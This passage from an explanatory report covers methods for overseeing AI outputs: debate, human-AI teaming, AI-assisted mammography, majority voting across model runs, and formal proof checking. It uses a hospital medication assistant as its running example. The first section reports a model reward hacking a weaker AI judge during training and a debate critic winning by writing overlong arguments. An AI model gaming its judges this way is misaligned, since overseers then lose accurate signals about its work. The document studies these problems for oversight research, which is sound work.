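Debate may also make it harder for models to learn to exploit their judges' mistakes during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without debate, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. When a copy of the model argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate, and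 stayed high as training continued. Training directly on correct answers produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

In early runs, however, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing long arguments. Limiting it to 150 words prevented this, but also left it less room to explain a complicated error. Elasky and colleagues found that once the judge had read one critique, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The hospital could therefore get most of the benefit from a short written objection, although neither experiment used human judges.

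### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

People and AI systems make different mistakes, so combining their judgements well could work better than relying on either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how large this gain could be. In July and August 2026, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual errors. For each item, they compared an AI's answer with the most common answer from three people working without help.

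| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Accuracy would reach 78.0% if someone could always pick the right answer when either the people or the AI, Anthropic's Sonnet, had it. People's errors correlated less with each AI's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). An unaided group of people therefore had more to add to Sonnet's answers than Gemini did.

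The researchers then tested two forms of help. In one, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

| Form of help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items the AI got wrong | Change on items the AI got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three possible answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | +7.3 points |
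| Task split into parts | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. The losses matter because a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. With the three possible answers, people corrected Sonnet on only about 7% of all items, down from 12.7%. Even always choosing the better of the person's and Sonnet's answers would then give only about 72% accuracy. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the possible answers and to 84.9% with the split task.

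Offering people a list of alternatives did not make them notice the right one. In a test of detecting deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right answer. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini split the items into parts and filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly checked its answers instead of working out their own.

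Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. For any given dataset, each condition had different participants, and it is unclear from the available records whether they were assigned randomly. Only 11 people judged the unsafe plans without AI help. The AIs could search the web when answering some of the factual questions on their own, but not when assisting people. This may explain part of a 26-point fall in people's accuracy on one factual test. Still, the overall pattern resembles the automation bias in the heart-sound trial, where doctors abandoned correct answers after seeing bad advice.

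No tested selection rule captured much of the potential gain. Most of the rules compared how confident the person and the AI were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help, even the rule that happened to score best on the test data averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI alone. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answer was right. The chance that Sonnet was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was 0.73, and the chance that people agreed more on a right answer than on a wrong one was only 0.64.

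In an earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success by showing people less. They asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual errors. Their AI checker was 87.7% accurate overall, but only 60.5% accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. A majority vote of people was 71.3% accurate on those sentences. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

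The researchers also tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. The only one that significantly improved accuracy was showing people the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict.

| | Without help | With evidence only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences the AI judged correctly | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Sentences the AI judged wrongly | 61.5% | 64.0% |

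Help that included the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, avoided that harm but didn't help when the AI was right. When people were shown only evidence for the uncertain sentences, the combined system reached 91.3%. The researchers had chosen the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflated the result a little.

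Even this benefit disappeared in a later round, when the people had more practice and did just as well without the evidence. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence in that round made them worse. The hospital could start by showing pharmacists the relevant lines of the patient's record and the dosing chart, while hiding the AI's verdict. It should then measure their sensitivity separately on cases where the AI is wrong, and repeat the measurement as they gain experience.

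### AI support in breast screening

Results were more favourable in a large medical trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, the AI scored the X-rays for risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI support had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026).

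The radiologists had a much better-defined task than Shi and colleagues' raters. They were deciding whether an X-ray showed signs of one disease, with the help of an AI built for that purpose. Raters who assess an AI's behaviour may have to decide what counts as deception before they can look for it. The radiologists' AI also directed their attention to the images most likely to show cancer, while people who see only a list of possible answers still have to work out where to look.

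Breast screening results can also be checked against later diagnoses. A cancer that everyone misses often grows until a doctor diagnoses it, so researchers can follow the screened women and count the cancers that appear between screenings. This lets them measure misses without relying on a more expert reviewer's opinion. A similar check is possible for some medication errors, but a deceptive answer that succeeds may never be discovered.

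However, the later evidence supports a smaller benefit than the headline figures do. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two groups were equal in size, the reported figures imply that screening detected about 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group. Much of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding extra cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that AI support can maintain or improve detection with much less reading, but weaker evidence that it can do the same in tasks where nobody later learns which cases the reviewers missed.

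### Combining several runs

Developers could also have several runs of an AI system check one another. Christiano proposed this method, called reliability amplification, because combining many AI agents into one more capable system can make failure more likely. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of failing, and one failure spoils the result, the whole system fails nearly 10% of the time.

In Christiano's scheme, three runs discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each run then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each run has probability ε of being bad, exactly one of the three is bad with probability about 3ε, and at least two are bad with probability about 3ε².

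Picking one of the three proposals at random would not improve reliability, because a bad run would be present about three times as often as with a single run, but its proposal would be chosen only a third of the time. The improvement has to come from the good runs identifying each other's good proposals. If they always can, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε², for example from 1% to 0.03%.

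This may be difficult when a question has many good answers. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good runs each choose a different answer and can't tell which others are good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. A bad run that is much more capable than the others could also persuade them to approve a harmful proposal. For a plan with many steps, the runs have to agree on the plan as well as the first action, or the later steps will depend on whichever run won the first vote.

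The scheme also assumes that runs fail at random, regardless of the question. Suppose a certain abbreviation makes the medication assistant wrongly write a daily methotrexate order 90% of the time. In a majority vote of three runs, the wrong order wins about 97% of the time, so repetition makes the failure more likely.

Different models can share errors too, as the panels of AI judges did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

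Voting can still be extremely effective when errors are scattered. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate run of a language model and kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. They also discarded badly formatted answers, which were more likely to contain other mistakes. If each run is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

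1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The formula also shows that the method fails if p is below one half, because a larger lead then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The puzzle suited the method unusually well because the researchers knew how to divide it into steps and a program could tell whether two answers matched, neither of which is true of checking a patient's treatment.

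### Replacing human review with proof

A proof checker accepts an argument only when each step follows from the stated rules, so it rejects an invalid step even if the step is persuasive or every model makes the same error.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need more than 20 years to read it. Computers could check the proof independently, so nobody had to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification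 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still have to review the statement that the proof establishes. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of one half. Mathematicians have to confirm that the formal version means the same thing. If it defined the zeta function wrongly, the computer could correctly verify a proof of something else. Mathematicians also have to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

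Reviewers also have to trust the checker. Lean passes each proof to a small core program, the kernel, and a bug there could let an invalid step through. Checking the same proof with independently written programs reduces this risk. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that further computer checks confirmed the result, including in a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

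The same approach could prove that software never produces a particular failure. Such a proof covers every permitted input, so reviewers don't need to read roughly 3/p clean outputs to rule out a failure rate of p. But someone has to define the failure exactly and describe the relevant parts of the world correctly, which is possible for only some parts of many high-stakes tasks.

| Task | What a proof could cover | What people would still have to judge |
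| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering medication | No accepted order breaks the listed dose, schedule and allergy rules | Whether the record is correct and the treatment suits the patient |
| Shutting down a reactor | The software orders a shutdown whenever a reading crosses a set limit | Whether the sensors and limits cover real accidents |
| Running security software | The program never reads memory it has no permission to use | Whether the permissions are right |
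| Driving a car | The planned route keeps a set distance from every detected object | Whether the car has detected everyone on the road |
| Replying to a suicidal person | The reply includes a crisis line's number | Whether the reply will help that person |

A language model that drafts medication orders is far too complicated for anyone to prove that all its drafts are safe. The hospital could instead place a small, separate program after it to block any order that breaks the rules, and prove that this program works. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) analysed such combinations, in which one part is ordinary software and the other is simple enough that it may be perfect. If p_A is the chance that the ordinary part fails on a demand, and p_B is the chance that the simple part is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most

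p_A × p_B.

A perfect simple part never fails, and the formula makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect one fails whenever the ordinary part does. Suppose the assistant drafts a fatal schedule once in 1,000 orders, and engineers are 99% sure that the blocking program is perfect. The chance that a fatal schedule gets past both is then at most one in 100,000. To establish the same limit at 95% confidence by human review alone, pharmacists would have to read about 300,000 drafts without finding a fatal schedule.

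Here, "perfect" must mean that the program blocks every fatal schedule. A proof can show only that the program follows its written rules, so the hospital's 99% must also cover the chance that the rules are incomplete. The hospital also has only opinions about p_A and p_B, not exact values, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. For example, if the pharmacists who corrected the assistant's training data also wrote the rules, and they all believe that a weekly drug is safe to take every day, the assistant may draft the fatal order and the program will let it through.
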